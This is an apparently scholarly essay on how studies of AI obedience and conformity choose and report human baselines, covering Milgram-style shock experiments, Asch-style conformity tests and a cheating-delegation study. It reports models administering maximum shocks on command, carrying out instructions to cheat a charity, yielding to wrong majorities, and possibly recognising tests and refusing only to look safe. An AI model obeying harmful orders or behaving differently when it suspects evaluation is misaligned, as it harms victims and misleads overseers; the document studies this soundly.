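In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) gave each of 11 models the teacher's role, while a program played the experimenter and the learner. The experimenter reads out two words, and the learner repeats them in the same order or swaps them. After each mistake, the experimenter tells the model to press the next of 12 buttons. The model has to start its reply with PRESSED or REFUSE, and may then add a comment.

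Pihlakas and Dagohoy changed three features of the procedure, which gave them eight versions:

- **Comments:** The model's earlier comments either stayed in the conversation or disappeared from it, leaving only the words PRESSED and REFUSE.
- **Last prod:** The fifth and last prod was either Milgram's "You have no other choice, you must go on" or a threat to shut the model down.
- **Forced presses:** The model either made every decision itself, or the program inserted PRESSED on its behalf at every odd-numbered button.

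They ran each version 30 times with each model, for a total of 2,640 runs. The version closest to Milgram's procedure keeps the comments, uses his last prod and has no forced presses. The table shows the results for that version and for the same version without the comments.

| Model | Runs reaching the last button, comments kept | Average highest button, comments kept | Runs reaching the last button, comments removed |
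|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 of 30 | 11.9 | 29 of 30 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 of 30 | 10.8 | 20 of 30 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 15 of 30 | 10.4 | 30 of 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 of 30 | 9.0 | 7 of 30 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 of 30 | 0.8 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 30 | 8.2 | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 30 | 7.4 | 18 of 30 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 30 | 5.3 | 0 of 30 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 of 30 | 5.2 | 0 of 30 |
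| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 of 30 | 4.1 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 30 | 3.5 | 0 of 30 |
| All models | 65 of 330 (20%) | 7.0 | 105 of 330 (32%) |

Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that most models "reached or approached the final shock level before refusing". This refers to the highest button each model pressed in any of its runs. Ten of the 11 models pressed the last button at least once, but MiniMax did so in only one of its 240 runs. Milgram's 65% is a share of people, so the comparable figure is the share of runs that reached the last button. That share was 30% across all eight versions and 20% in the version closest to Milgram's. Three models accounted for 63 of the 65 fully obedient runs in that version.

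Readers could therefore conclude from the paper's title that these models were about as obedient as people, when most were far less obedient. The pooled 20% is not a good summary either, because it depends on which models were selected. To compare a particular model with Milgram's participants, readers should use that model's own row.

The procedure also differs from Milgram's in ways that could raise or lower obedience. Milgram's machine had 30 buttons, not 20 as Pihlakas and Dagohoy say. Fewer buttons mean fewer chances to refuse. If a model had the same chance of refusing at every button and reached the 12th in 65% of runs, it would reach the 30th in 34% (0.65 raised to the power of 30/12). But Pihlakas and Dagohoy point out that more, smaller steps might make each one easier to accept.

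The prods probably biased the comparison in the other direction. Milgram's experimenter started again from the first prod each time a teacher balked. In the AI version, the count carries over from one button to the next, so a model that objects at several buttons runs out of prods and the session ends at a point where Milgram's experimenter would have continued.

The learner also goes silent later, after the 11th button, so the model has only one more shock to give. Milgram's fully obedient teachers in the standard conditions gave at least eight shocks after the learner went silent.

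**Unreadable answers.** When a reply did not start with one of the two required words, the program discarded it and asked again. Pihlakas and Dagohoy believe that most of these replies were refusals, though they have not yet checked. If so, a model could refuse in its own words, get the same request again and then comply. The retry would be an extra prod that did not count towards the limit of five.

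The scoring of unreadable answers matters most for the two gpt-oss models, which gave such answers between 32% and 62% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. In the version closest to Milgram's, gpt-oss-20B reached the last button in 67% of runs, almost exactly the human rate. But about 40% of its replies were unreadable, so the match could easily be a result of how they were scored.

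The scoring can also lower the obedience rate. If a model gave too many unreadable answers in a row, the program ended the run and counted it as a refusal, even if the model had been trying to comply. Measuring this effect would require reading the discarded replies and recalculating the rate, with each refusal either prompting a prod or ending the run, as it would have in Milgram's laboratory.

**Removed comments.** In the two versions in the table, DeepSeek-V3 never reached the last button when it could see its earlier comments, but reached it in 18 of 30 runs when it could not. Milgram's participants could remember their own objections, so his experiment has no equivalent of the versions without comments, and 65% is not a suitable baseline for them. Those versions are still useful for testing AI agents whose software shortens their history.

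The forced presses have no human equivalent either. They raised the share of fully obedient runs from 26% to 35%, averaged across the other features. But the model made only six of the 12 decisions in those runs, so it had half as many chances to refuse. The shutdown threat barely changed the share of runs that reached the last button, which was 31% with the threat and 30% without it.

### A reported obedience rate of 79%

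A higher figure comes from an interview with Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa in CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team put several AI agents, including two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi, through a digital version of Milgram's experiment. Ben-Zion said that 79% went to 450 volts, and compared this with Milgram's 65%.

CTech describes the result as nearly 80% of the models, but it is much more likely to be a share of runs, because there were only four models. When asked how many times the team had repeated the experiment, Ben-Zion answered "Eighty times", which could mean 80 runs in total or 80 for each model. Both are consistent with the percentage, since 63 of 80 and 253 of 320 both round to 79%.

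The choice between 80 and 320 runs does not change the comparison with Milgram. The margin of error on the gap of 14 percentage points is about 17 points with 80 runs and still about 15 points with 320, because most of the uncertainty comes from Milgram's 40 participants. More runs would give a more precise estimate for the models, but the study would still not show that they are more obedient than people.

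A single rate could also hide large differences between models. If four models had 20 runs each, three could have obeyed every time and the fourth only three times, and the total would still be 63 of 80. Pihlakas and Dagohoy's results ranged from 0% to 93% in one version, so differences this large are plausible.

The 65% may not be the right human figure. Ben-Zion says that all of Milgram's participants reached at least 300 volts, which is true of condition 1, but he describes a learner who pleads to stop, which comes from later conditions. If the digital learner pleads, the closest human rates are 62.5% when the learner doesn't mention a heart problem, and 65% and 50% when he does.

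More seriously, Ben-Zion says that Milgram's participants were told 450 volts could be fatal, and that the AI agents knew this too. Milgram's experimenter actually told participants that the shocks would cause no permanent tissue damage. If the agents' instructions mentioned death, the agents had a stronger reason to refuse than Milgram's participants did, and nobody knows how many people would have continued after the same warning.

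The team also told any model that refused because it was an AI to imagine that it was human. This instruction overrode those refusals, so the team did not count them. It also changed the question from what the model would do to what it predicted a person would do, and these questions need different baselines. The study would be easier to interpret if the team reported the rate both with and without these refusals.

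Ben-Zion concludes that AI agents can carry out dangerous actions even when they judge them to be wrong. That conclusion does not depend on Milgram's 65% obedience rate. An agent that followed an order to kill someone in 79% of cases would be unacceptable whatever people did in 1961. The human figure matters only for the further claim that AI behaves much as people do.

### Changed answers counted as conformity

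*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested conformity with 3,299 multiple-choice questions from a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answered each question first alone and then again after six other agents, whose answers the researchers had written.

In their appendix, Weng and colleagues write that about 37% of Asch's participants conformed at least once. The correct figure is 76%, and 37% is the share of answers that conformed. Weng and colleagues do not use the figure to judge their models, but a reader who took it from the paper as a human baseline would underestimate the share of people who conformed by about half.

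Three of their tests are designed to mislead the model. The rates below are averages for the largest model in each of five series. They show how often a model wrongly answered a question it had answered correctly alone.

| Test | What the other agents do | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guidance | Give the same wrong answer | 23.5% |
| Trust | Answer correctly in earlier rounds, then give the same wrong answer | 31.3% |
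| Doubt | Answer wrongly in earlier rounds, then give the correct answer | 47.2% |

The 31.3% is a doubtful match for Asch's result, although the two figures are very close. In the trust test, the model first faces a wrong majority after several rounds in which the group was right. Asch's participants were in that position on their first critical trial, when only 17% made an error. Asch's lines were also easy to judge, whereas Weng and colleagues chose difficult questions, including some about sarcasm and film recommendations that have no clear right answer. People would probably rely on a group more for these questions than for Asch's lines.

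A model that gives a wrong answer on the doubt test has rejected a group that was right, so the test does not measure yielding. Asch's participants could have done the same on the neutral trials but almost never did, although they had heard the group give wrong answers on other trials. The 47.2% is therefore not comparable to Asch's 37%.

Even the wrong-guidance rate probably includes answers that the group did not influence, because models can answer the same question differently each time. A model that gets a hard question right half the time, and happens to get it right alone, has a 50% chance of getting it wrong on the next attempt even if no one tries to influence it.

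The results for Llama3-70B suggest that this happened often. With wrong guidance, 14.7% of its right answers became wrong, but its accuracy changed by only 2.2 percentage points. If it had answered at least half of the questions correctly alone, those errors would have lowered its accuracy by at least seven points, and it must have regained at least five by changing other answers from wrong to right. It can't have copied those right answers, because all the other agents were wrong.

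Weng and colleagues could correct for this by having each model answer all the questions alone a second time and subtracting the share of right answers that became wrong without a group. Until someone does, the 23.5% is better treated as an upper limit on yielding than as a rate to compare with people.

The differences between models are large enough to remain after such a correction. With wrong guidance, Qwen2-7B lost 95.3% of its right answers and Llama3.1-70B only 9.2%. Because models differ this much, comparing them with a human figure could not show that language models as a group are more or less conformist than people.

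### A conformity rate of 13.3% beside a human 32%

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) removed most of this problem in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They had 12 models always give their most likely answer instead of choosing at random among likely ones, and scored each model only on questions it had answered correctly alone. Seven other participants then gave the same wrong answer, and the conformity rate counts only answers that matched this wrong answer. Each cell of the design had 100 critical trials.

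The nine tasks include a text version of Asch's experiment, in which rows of equals signs stand for the lines. The others test knowledge and logical reasoning. The models conformed on 13.3% of trials, averaged over all nine tasks. Soffer and colleagues compare this with a human rate of 32%, which makes the models appear less than half as conformist as people.

Much of that gap comes from the choice of human figure. The 32% is an average over many critical trials in one session, in which the group repeatedly contradicted participants. The models began every trial with no memory of earlier ones, so their closest human equivalent is again Asch's first critical trial, which had a 17% error rate. The 95% interval for that rate is 11% to 25%, which includes the models' 13.3%.

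The 17% from Asch's first trial is an imperfect match for a test with one question per conversation, but that does not make 32% the better choice. The 17% counts every error, while the models' rate leaves out wrong answers that differed from the majority's. Asch's participants had also already heard the group answer correctly twice, and they spoke their own answers aloud.

The models' average also depends heavily on one small model. Llama-3.2-3B conformed on 40.8% of trials, and no other model conformed on more than 16.9%. Without Llama-3.2-3B, the average would be about 10.8%, just below the human interval. All 12 models are much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so neither average describes current AI systems in general.

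When Soffer and colleagues told the models to explain their reasoning before answering, the conformity rate fell to 6.7%. This is clearly below 17%, but Asch did not ask his participants to justify each answer first. People who had to explain their choice of line might also have yielded less. Only a human group given the same instruction could show whether the models are more independent.

**In-groups and out-groups.** Soffer and colleagues also told the models that the majority belonged to their own group or to another one. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or simply "Group Blue" and "Group Green". Conformity was 16.7% with an own-group majority and 7.6% with an other-group majority. Soffer and colleagues call this difference much smaller than the one in people, citing the rates of 58% and 8% that Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues found in 1990.

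The models' gap of nine points looks small compared with the 50 points in that experiment, but ordinary compared with the about seven points that Bond and Smith estimated from many US experiments.

In the last set of tests, one of the seven participants was an ally who gave the correct answer. The table shows the conformity rates for tests without the instruction to reason.

| Who forms the wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
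|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

In Asch's experiment, an ally who always gave the right answer cut yielding to about a sixth of its usual level. A similar effect would have cut the models' rate of yielding from 16.7% to about 3%. But an ally from the models' own group made no difference, and an ally from the other group made them follow the wrong majority more often.

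This is the best evidence in the study that models and people respond differently. It compares changes within each experiment, so it does not depend on whether 32% or 17% is the right starting point. However, Asch's allies had no group label, and his participants had the same ally throughout the session, while the models had an ally for only a single question. Weng and colleagues found something similar without labels. When one of the six other agents disagreed with the majority in the trust test, Qwen2-72B's error rate rose from about 30% to 39.9%.

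### Comparing a model with its own answers

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) cites no human rate. It argues that Asch's experiment worked because judging lines is easy and natural for people. For language models, the study replaces line judging with filling in a missing word, which is close to what models learn to do in training.

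They tested two recent models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences. One was about an old bridge that looked solid although its supports were badly "______". The experiment had three steps:

1. The model filled in the blank 100 times, in separate conversations, which showed which words it preferred.
2. It chose between four words 100 times without a group. Two of the words were the pair under study, and the other two were fillers.
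3. It made the same choice 100 times after one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word in the pair that it had chosen less often.

The result is the difference between how often a model picks a word with a group and how often it picks it alone. If the model picks the word in 10% of its answers alone and 40% with a group, the shift is 30 percentage points. The same subtraction gives a rise of 36 points in Asch's experiment.

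The size of the shift depended on how close the group's word was to the model's own first choice. With ten other participants, it averaged:

- 49 points when the group chose another word that the model often gave
- 30 points for a word the model had never given but that left the meaning of the sentence largely the same
- 24 points for a word that kept some of the meaning
- 0 points for a word that largely changed the meaning

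Asch's figures suit none of these cases well. The effect in the first case is closest in size to his 36 points, but the group's word there is a good answer that the model often gives on its own, so agreeing with the group is a matter of taste rather than a denial of what one can see. The last case is the most like Asch's plainly wrong line, and the models did not yield at all there. Even in that case, the group's word changes the meaning of the sentence but can still fit the blank, so it is not wrong in the way his lines were.

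The pattern is easier to compare with people than the rates are. In Bond and Smith's analysis, people also yielded more when the wrong line was closer to the right one. Group size had a similar effect on models and people. The models' shift grew until there were five other participants and hardly changed between five and ten. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou say this contradicts the intuition that conformity should grow with the group, but Asch also found that yielding levelled off, at three or more actors. But a single other participant moved the models by 22 points on words they already liked, while a single actor got Asch's participants to yield on about 3% of trials.

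The method slightly exaggerates the shift because the group always picks the word that the model chose less often alone. If a model has no preference between two words, chance will usually make one of them less frequent in 100 answers, with an average count of about 46. In the next 100 answers, that word would tend to return to about 50, a rise of four points without any influence from the group. This effect is far too small to explain shifts of 22 to 49 points, but it could matter for a model with a small shift. Using one set of answers to choose the word and another to measure the starting rate would remove the problem.

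Rajasekaran and Vasileiou link informational influence to words that a model already gives on its own, and normative influence to words that it otherwise never gives. These labels do not match Deutsch and Gerard's distinction, because a model can also adopt a new word through informational influence, by treating the group's choice as evidence that the word is good. To isolate normative influence, a researcher would have to vary whether the group can see the model's answer.

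### Contamination

Aher and colleagues accept that their models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of the simulated experiments. This contamination affects each use of a human baseline differently.

In a simulation, contamination can make a model's results match the human figures without any understanding of people. A model trained on many reports that 65% of Milgram's participants obeyed could write stories in which about 65% obey. In a test of the model's own behaviour, contamination could push the result either way. Texts about Milgram usually present obedience as a warning, which might lead a model to refuse. But they also describe a session that continues to 450 volts, and a model might continue the familiar story.

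The comparison with people is uneven because Burger, like Franzen and Mader, excluded people who knew the original experiment, while a model's training data probably includes descriptions of it.

The AI studies differ in how likely it is that their models had seen the test material in training. Ben-Zion's team gave its agents the same scenario as Milgram's participants, so the agents could easily recognize it. Pihlakas and Dagohoy changed the buttons and the memory task but kept Milgram's last prod almost word for word. Soffer and colleagues took eight of their nine tasks from public question sets. This avoids Asch's lines, but a model may have already seen the questions with their answers, which would give it a stronger reason to ignore the group than a person seeing them for the first time.

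To avoid contamination, Aher and colleagues also invented a new scenario in which an authority orders people to cause harm. The new scenario makes it harder for a model to repeat a known result, but it has no published human baseline, so the researcher has to recruit a matched group of human participants.

Milgram's less famous conditions allow an easier check. A researcher can have the model simulate participants who see two fellow teachers refuse, and others who read out the words while someone else presses the switches. Milgram's participants obeyed at a rate of 10% in the first condition and 92.5% in the second. If the model produces about 65% in both, it is probably repeating the famous figure. Matching Milgram's rates would not rule out recall, because the results for these conditions are also public and a model could have learned them.

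A model has probably learned from descriptions of an experiment if it reproduces a common mistake in secondary sources more closely than the actual result. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 people in Asch's experiment, and 37 of them yield at least once. In the real experiment, 76% of participants did so, but 37% matches the error in Weng and colleagues' appendix.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compared a model's answers with and without a group, which removes some of the effect of its training data. Training data about the right answer influences both sets of answers, so its effect largely cancels out. The effect of training data about Asch's experiment does not cancel out, because only the version with a group could trigger it.

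### Recognition of the test

A model could know nothing about Milgram and still conclude that nobody is getting hurt. Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that their models thought the shocks "were or could have been real", but report no measurement of this. As evidence that the agents believed it, Ben-Zion offers that his team did not tell them the experiment was a simulation, and that the agents later rated higher voltages as less moral. Neither point shows that the agents believed the learner was real. They could give those ratings without believing it, just as people can rank the crimes in a novel by how wrong they are without thinking that any of them happened.

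Milgram at least asked his participants what they had believed, and the answers changed the obedience rate depending on who counted as a believer. Recognition could change an AI result much more. Suppose that r is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, and a is its obedience rate in those runs. The rate in the other runs is then:

- rate without recognition = (observed rate − r × a) ÷ (1 − r)

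If the model recognised the test in half of the runs and always obeyed in those runs, the observed rate of 79% implies a rate of (0.79 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 58%, in the other half. If it recognised the test in a fifth of the runs and always refused in those runs in order to look safe, its rate in the rest was 0.79 ÷ 0.8, or 99%. The first result is below Milgram's 65% and the second is far above it, so the observed rate alone does not show whether the model is more obedient than people.

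Recognition can distort conformity tests as well. Soffer and colleagues tell their models that they are taking part in a study, which Asch's participants also knew. But a model that concludes that seven identical wrong answers must be a set-up would ignore them and appear independent. Asch left out the few participants who showed suspicion, whereas the AI studies count every run with a usable answer.

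The fall from 13.3% to 6.7% with reasoning could be partly due to this, because explaining an answer gives a model more opportunity to notice that the group's answers are implausible, and perhaps that someone planted them. A researcher could search the explanations for mentions of this but would miss some cases, because, as Soffer and colleagues warn, written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer.

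Asking the model afterwards whether it thought the situation was real has a similar weakness to Milgram's questionnaire, because the question suggests that it might not have been. A better approach is to run a second version that tells the model the learner is fictional. If obedience is much higher in that version, the model was probably treating the original as at least somewhat real.

If the two rates are the same, the result is ambiguous, as it was when Holland tipped off some of his participants and found no significant change in obedience. The model may have assumed all along that the learner was fictional, or it may behave the same way whether he is real or not. The difference matters for safety because only in the second case would the model be willing to hurt a real person.

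The openly fictional version has a human baseline in the text version of Slater and colleagues' virtual experiment, where every participant gave every shock. If a model's explanations treat the learner as fictional, an obedience rate near 100% would be similar to that human result.

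## Choosing and reporting the human baseline

A researcher who already has an AI result can often find one human figure that makes it look alarming and another that makes it look reassuring. To avoid this, the researcher should choose the baseline before running the model, in this order:

1. State the purpose. Simulating people, judging whether a model can be trusted and comparing causes of obedience require different human figures.
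2. Match the condition. The human experiment should resemble the AI test in its authority, its victim and what the participant has to do.
3. Match the measure. A share of runs goes with a share of people, and a share of decisions with a share of decisions.
4. Fix the unit of analysis, which is whatever counts as one independent observation.
5. Report an interval for the AI rate, the human rate and the difference between them.
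6. Decide whether to test people afresh. This is necessary if no published condition is close enough, if too few people took part in it, or if the model will replace people whose behaviour nobody has measured.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends preregistration, which means recording the plan before collecting data. The plan should cover the prompts, the model and its version, and the analysis. It should also specify the human baseline. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, points out that AI runs are cheap enough for a researcher to try dozens of prompts and settings and report only the one that gave a significant result. Switching to another human baseline is even easier, because the figures are already published.

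### A worked example

Suppose 63 of 80 AI runs (79%) reach 450 volts. Ben-Zion gave CTech the same rate, and his total number of runs may have been 80.

A z-test compares two rates by dividing the gap between them by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. Here x is the number who obeyed and n is the number tested, with 1 for the AI runs and 2 for the people:

- shared rate p = (x₁ + x₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)
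- standard error = √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))
- z = (x₁/n₁ − x₂/n₂) ÷ standard error

If the human figure is 26 of 40, p is 89 ÷ 120, or 0.742. The standard error is 0.085, and z is 0.1375 ÷ 0.085, or 1.62. The gap is not significant at the 5% level, which requires a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a z beyond those cutoffs only 5% of the time.

The table shows the test repeated with three human figures from Haslam and colleagues. Each interval for the difference combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates being compared.

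| Human figure | Human rate | AI rate minus human rate | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1, no feedback | 26 of 40 (65%) | +14 points | −3 to +31 | 1.6 |
| 21 conditions pooled | 323 of 740 (43.6%) | +35 points | +24 to +43 | 6.0 |
| Condition 13, another teacher presses the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | −14 points | −25 to +1 | −1.9 |

Depending on the human baseline chosen, a researcher could report from the same 63 runs that the model did not differ significantly from people, that it was far more obedient, or that it was somewhat less obedient, with the difference just short of significance.

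The right comparison depends on what happened in the AI test, not on the size of z. The pooled rate has by far the largest z partly because it comes from 740 people, but most of their set-ups differ from that of any single AI test.

A gap that is not statistically significant does not show that the model and the people were equally obedient. In the comparison with condition 1, the interval runs from the model being slightly less obedient than the men to it being 31 points more obedient. To claim that the rates are equivalent, a researcher should decide beforehand the largest gap that would be unimportant, perhaps ten points, and then show that the whole interval falls within that limit in either direction. A ten-point limit cannot be met with condition 1, however many times the AI is run, because sampling error from Milgram's 40 men alone contributes a margin of about 15 points either way.

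The comparison with condition 13 is so close to the significance threshold that the choice of formula matters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates a separate standard error for each group instead of using a shared rate. (This is Evan Miller, not the Miller who commented on Burger's replication.) By that method, z is −2.2, which is significant. A researcher should choose the formula in advance and treat a result that depends on the formula as uncertain.

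### Why 80 runs are not 80 people

These tests treat each AI run as if it came from a different individual. Milgram's 40 men each had their own upbringing and opinions, but 80 runs of one model are more like one man going through the experiment 80 times with no memory of the earlier sessions.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, calls this mistake pseudoreplication, or "counting non-independent observations as if they were independent." It recommends finding the level at which the experiment really starts over and counting units at that level.

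For a language model, that level depends on the claim. Lin explains that runs in separate conversations can be independent samples of what one model does with one prompt. If all 80 runs came from one model, they can support a claim that this model, with this prompt, obeys more or less often than Milgram's participants, but not the same claim about AI models in general. Even Ben-Zion's four models included two versions of ChatGPT, which may well behave alike.

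In the version of Pihlakas and Dagohoy's experiment closest to Milgram's, the obedience rate across 330 runs was 20%. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points. But three of the 11 models produced nearly all the fully obedient runs, so a different choice of models could easily have produced a very different rate. Treating each model's rate as a single observation gives a margin of about 23 points.

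Statisticians express the loss of information through the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of all the variation that comes from differences between models. It is 0 if all models have the same obedience rate and 1 if each model does the same thing in every run. With m runs of each model:

- design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation
- effective number of observations = number of runs ÷ design effect

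In Pihlakas and Dagohoy's version, the correlation is about 0.67. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.67, or about 20, so the 330 runs contain about as much information about models in general as 16 independent observations.

If the 80 runs in the worked example were 20 runs of each of four models, and those models differed as much as Pihlakas and Dagohoy's did, the runs would carry about as much information as six independent observations. The z against the pooled human rate would then fall from 6.0 to about 1.7, and the z against condition 1 from 1.6 to about 0.7. A z-test on six observations is rough, but it shows that the difference from the pooled rate could lose its statistical significance.

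More runs of the same four models would hardly help. Even with 1,000 runs of each, the effective sample size would still be about six. A researcher who wants to generalize about AI models needs more models, preferably from different developers. A researcher with only a few should report each model separately and make no general claim.

Ordinary AI benchmarks have the same problem when many questions are about one passage. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test.

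Prompt wording is another source of variation, and repeated runs of the same prompt cannot measure it. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which trivial changes, such as relabelling the options, could make models change their answers more than 70% of the time. If all 80 runs use one prompt, the result may be specific to its wording. Ten wordings with eight runs each would give a better estimate of how the model responds to the situation.

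Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, does not solve the problem either. At a temperature of zero, a model should give nearly the same answer in every run, so 80 runs of one prompt would produce a result close to 0% or 100%. That result would look very consistent but amount to one observation. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because this also changes the behaviour under study.

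### Testing people and models on the same task

Testing human participants under the same conditions as the AI, with the same measures, removes most of the guesswork from the comparison. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) is a good model, although it concerns cheating rather than physical harm.

In one study, 390 people each wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for an AI agent, who would report ten die rolls for them. The writers earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they would earn most if the agent reported ten sixes whatever the dice showed.

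Another 975 people and GPT-4 then acted as agents. They were given the instructions and the real die rolls, and reported ten numbers. Both the people and GPT-4 received some instructions written for people and some written for machines, without being told which were which, so a difference in their behaviour could not come from the writers having addressed people more politely than machines. Köbis and colleagues later gave the instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 as well.

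They repeated the comparison with a tax task. The writers earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, and 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. An agent who cheated fully declared no income, so the charity received nothing.

| | Full-cheating instructions carried out |
|---|---|
| People, across the two tasks | about 25% to 40% |
| Four AI models, tax task | about 60% |
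| Four AI models, die-roll task | about 95% |

The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so they earned less if they refused. When told to report honestly, both people and models nearly always did. The gap therefore comes from how people and models responded to the request to cheat, not from people being worse at following instructions.

When Köbis and colleagues compared the four models, they gave each model each instruction four times and kept the median result, so the four runs counted as one response.

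Their percentages should not become a new standard baseline. The people risked a few cents, and the models all date from 2024 or earlier. The models were more compliant than the people, but the gap depended on the task, even though both tasks involved mild cheating. It was at least 55 percentage points for die rolls but could have been as small as 20 for taxes.

The human and AI arms should also have the same safeguards. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instruction was the most effective way to stop the models cheating. If a developer plans to use a model with such a ban, the people in the matched human arm should read the same ban.

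If some participants recruited online are AI systems, or people pasting in a chatbot's answers, the human rate will move towards the AI rate. Köbis and colleagues blocked pasting and used automated checks to limit this. They excluded 41 of the 993 participants who wrote tax instructions because they were probably bots, and another 257 because their instructions made no sense.

A matched human arm should also be larger than Milgram's groups. A researcher needs about 140 people and the same number of model runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 80%.

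### When the harm is severe

Köbis and colleagues could study real cheating without deceiving their participants because its effects were small. Researchers cannot do the same to test whether people would electrocute someone. They would have to either put someone in real danger, which is unacceptable, or make participants believe the danger is real.

Milgram could do this because he worked before universities had ethics review boards. Haslam and colleagues describe his participants' agreement as "uninformed verbal consent" and note that the participants signed a waiver releasing Yale from legal responsibility. The later shortened versions avoided the worst of the stress but also left out the most severe shocks.

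The simplest alternative is to give people the same text as the model and ask them to respond to it. This matches the wording and the scoring without making participants believe that a stranger is dying. The resulting rate is a fair baseline for how the model responds to that text, but it does not measure what the same people would do in a laboratory.

Another option is to replace the severe harm with a small, real one that both people and models can cause, such as taking money from a charity or from another participant's bonus. But the researcher then has to assume that a difference between people and models found with small harms would persist with large ones. This assumption calls for caution because the gap between people and models changed between Köbis and colleagues' two tasks.

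For severe harm, the researcher can match the task and give up realism, or use Milgram's results and accept a poorer match. Reporting both is better, provided the researcher keeps the two rates separate.

### What readers need to know about the baseline

AI papers often omit human baselines, and those that include them usually give little detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that test how well models understand images. Forty-nine gave a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a score. Only one stated how long people had to answer, and only one gave the screen resolution.

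*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, says that a report should give the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and any differences between their test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. These requirements suit obedience and conformity tests equally well.

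For the worked example, a sufficient report might be:

> One model, with one prompt, reached 450 volts in 63 of 80 runs (79%, 95% interval 69% to 86%). In Milgram's no-feedback condition, 26 of 40 men did so (65%, 50% to 78%). The difference was 14 points (−3 to +31). The men heard the learner pound on the wall and had the experimenter in the room with them, whereas the model received the pounding and the experimenter's instructions as text. We chose the no-feedback condition before running the model.

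A reader who prefers another condition can redo the comparison from these counts. From the percentages alone, nobody could calculate an interval.

### How obedient a trustworthy model may be

A researcher deciding whether to trust a model with a job also needs a standard for how low its obedience rate has to be. The standard could be the average participant, the participants who refused, what people predict, or a fixed limit that does not depend on people.

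The case for using the **average participant** as the standard is practical. If a model replaces people and carries out fewer harmful orders than they would have, it reduces harm. Refusing to use the model because it is imperfect would leave the more obedient people in place.

But 65% is a failure rate. Milgram's result became famous because so many people did something they should have refused to do, and a model that did the same in 60% of runs would meet a standard set at 65%. Milgram's volunteers are also a poor substitute for the people who would otherwise do the model's job. A nurse or a bank clerk has training and can lose a licence or a career, while Milgram's participants answered an advertisement for an hour's work with a stranger.

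An average also doesn't show how failures combine. Suppose a harmful plan needs the cooperation of ten people, each of whom independently has a 65% probability of obeying. All ten would cooperate in 0.65^10, or 1.3%, of cases. Now suppose ten copies of one model replace them and always respond alike. If the model obeys 10% of harmful orders, all ten copies will cooperate in 10% of cases, over seven times as often as the people.

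The example simplifies the behavior of both people and models. People influence one another, as Milgram's conditions with fellow teachers show, and copies of a model can respond differently to the same prompt. But in the version of Pihlakas and Dagohoy's experiment closest to Milgram's, nine of the 11 models behaved nearly the same way every time. Copies share the same parameters and training, so whatever persuades one is likely to persuade the rest, and a safety standard based on an average person doesn't account for this.

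One possible baseline is the 14 men who refused to continue in Milgram's condition 1. They were under the same pressure as those who obeyed, and their behaviour shows that refusal was possible, so holding a model to this standard does not require it to do better than humans can.

But they refused very late, after an average of 21 shocks and never fewer than 20. If the standard only requires the model to stop before the end, it is the same as requiring an obedience rate of zero, and the human data add nothing. If the model only has to stop as early as these men did, it is allowed to give 20 shocks to a man who has started pounding on the wall. The refusers in condition 5 provide a better standard, because half of them had stopped by 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. The standard could reasonably require a model to stop there too.

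Milgram also had psychiatrists read a description of the experiment and estimate how many participants would obey to the end. According to Haslam and colleagues, the actual rate in the voice-feedback condition, 62.5%, was 500 times the psychiatrists' estimate, which puts that estimate at about one person in 800.

A paper should not present the psychiatrists' estimate as a human obedience rate, because they were predicting other people's behaviour and were badly wrong. The estimate still has some appeal as a standard, since it is close to what many people would expect of a decent person, and therefore perhaps of a machine. It also comes from people who were given a description of the situation, as a model is.

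Predictions people make about themselves suit only a model that answers the same question, not one that actually presses the switches.

A standard of one in a thousand is also hard to verify. If a model never obeys in 80 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. A researcher would need about 3,000 runs in which the model never obeys to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, and the result would apply only to the prompts tested.

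A researcher can instead set a fixed limit based on how bad the harm would be. For example, Ben-Zion told CTech that an agent giving dangerous medical advice 20% of the time would be unacceptable, a judgment that doesn't depend on how often doctors do the same.

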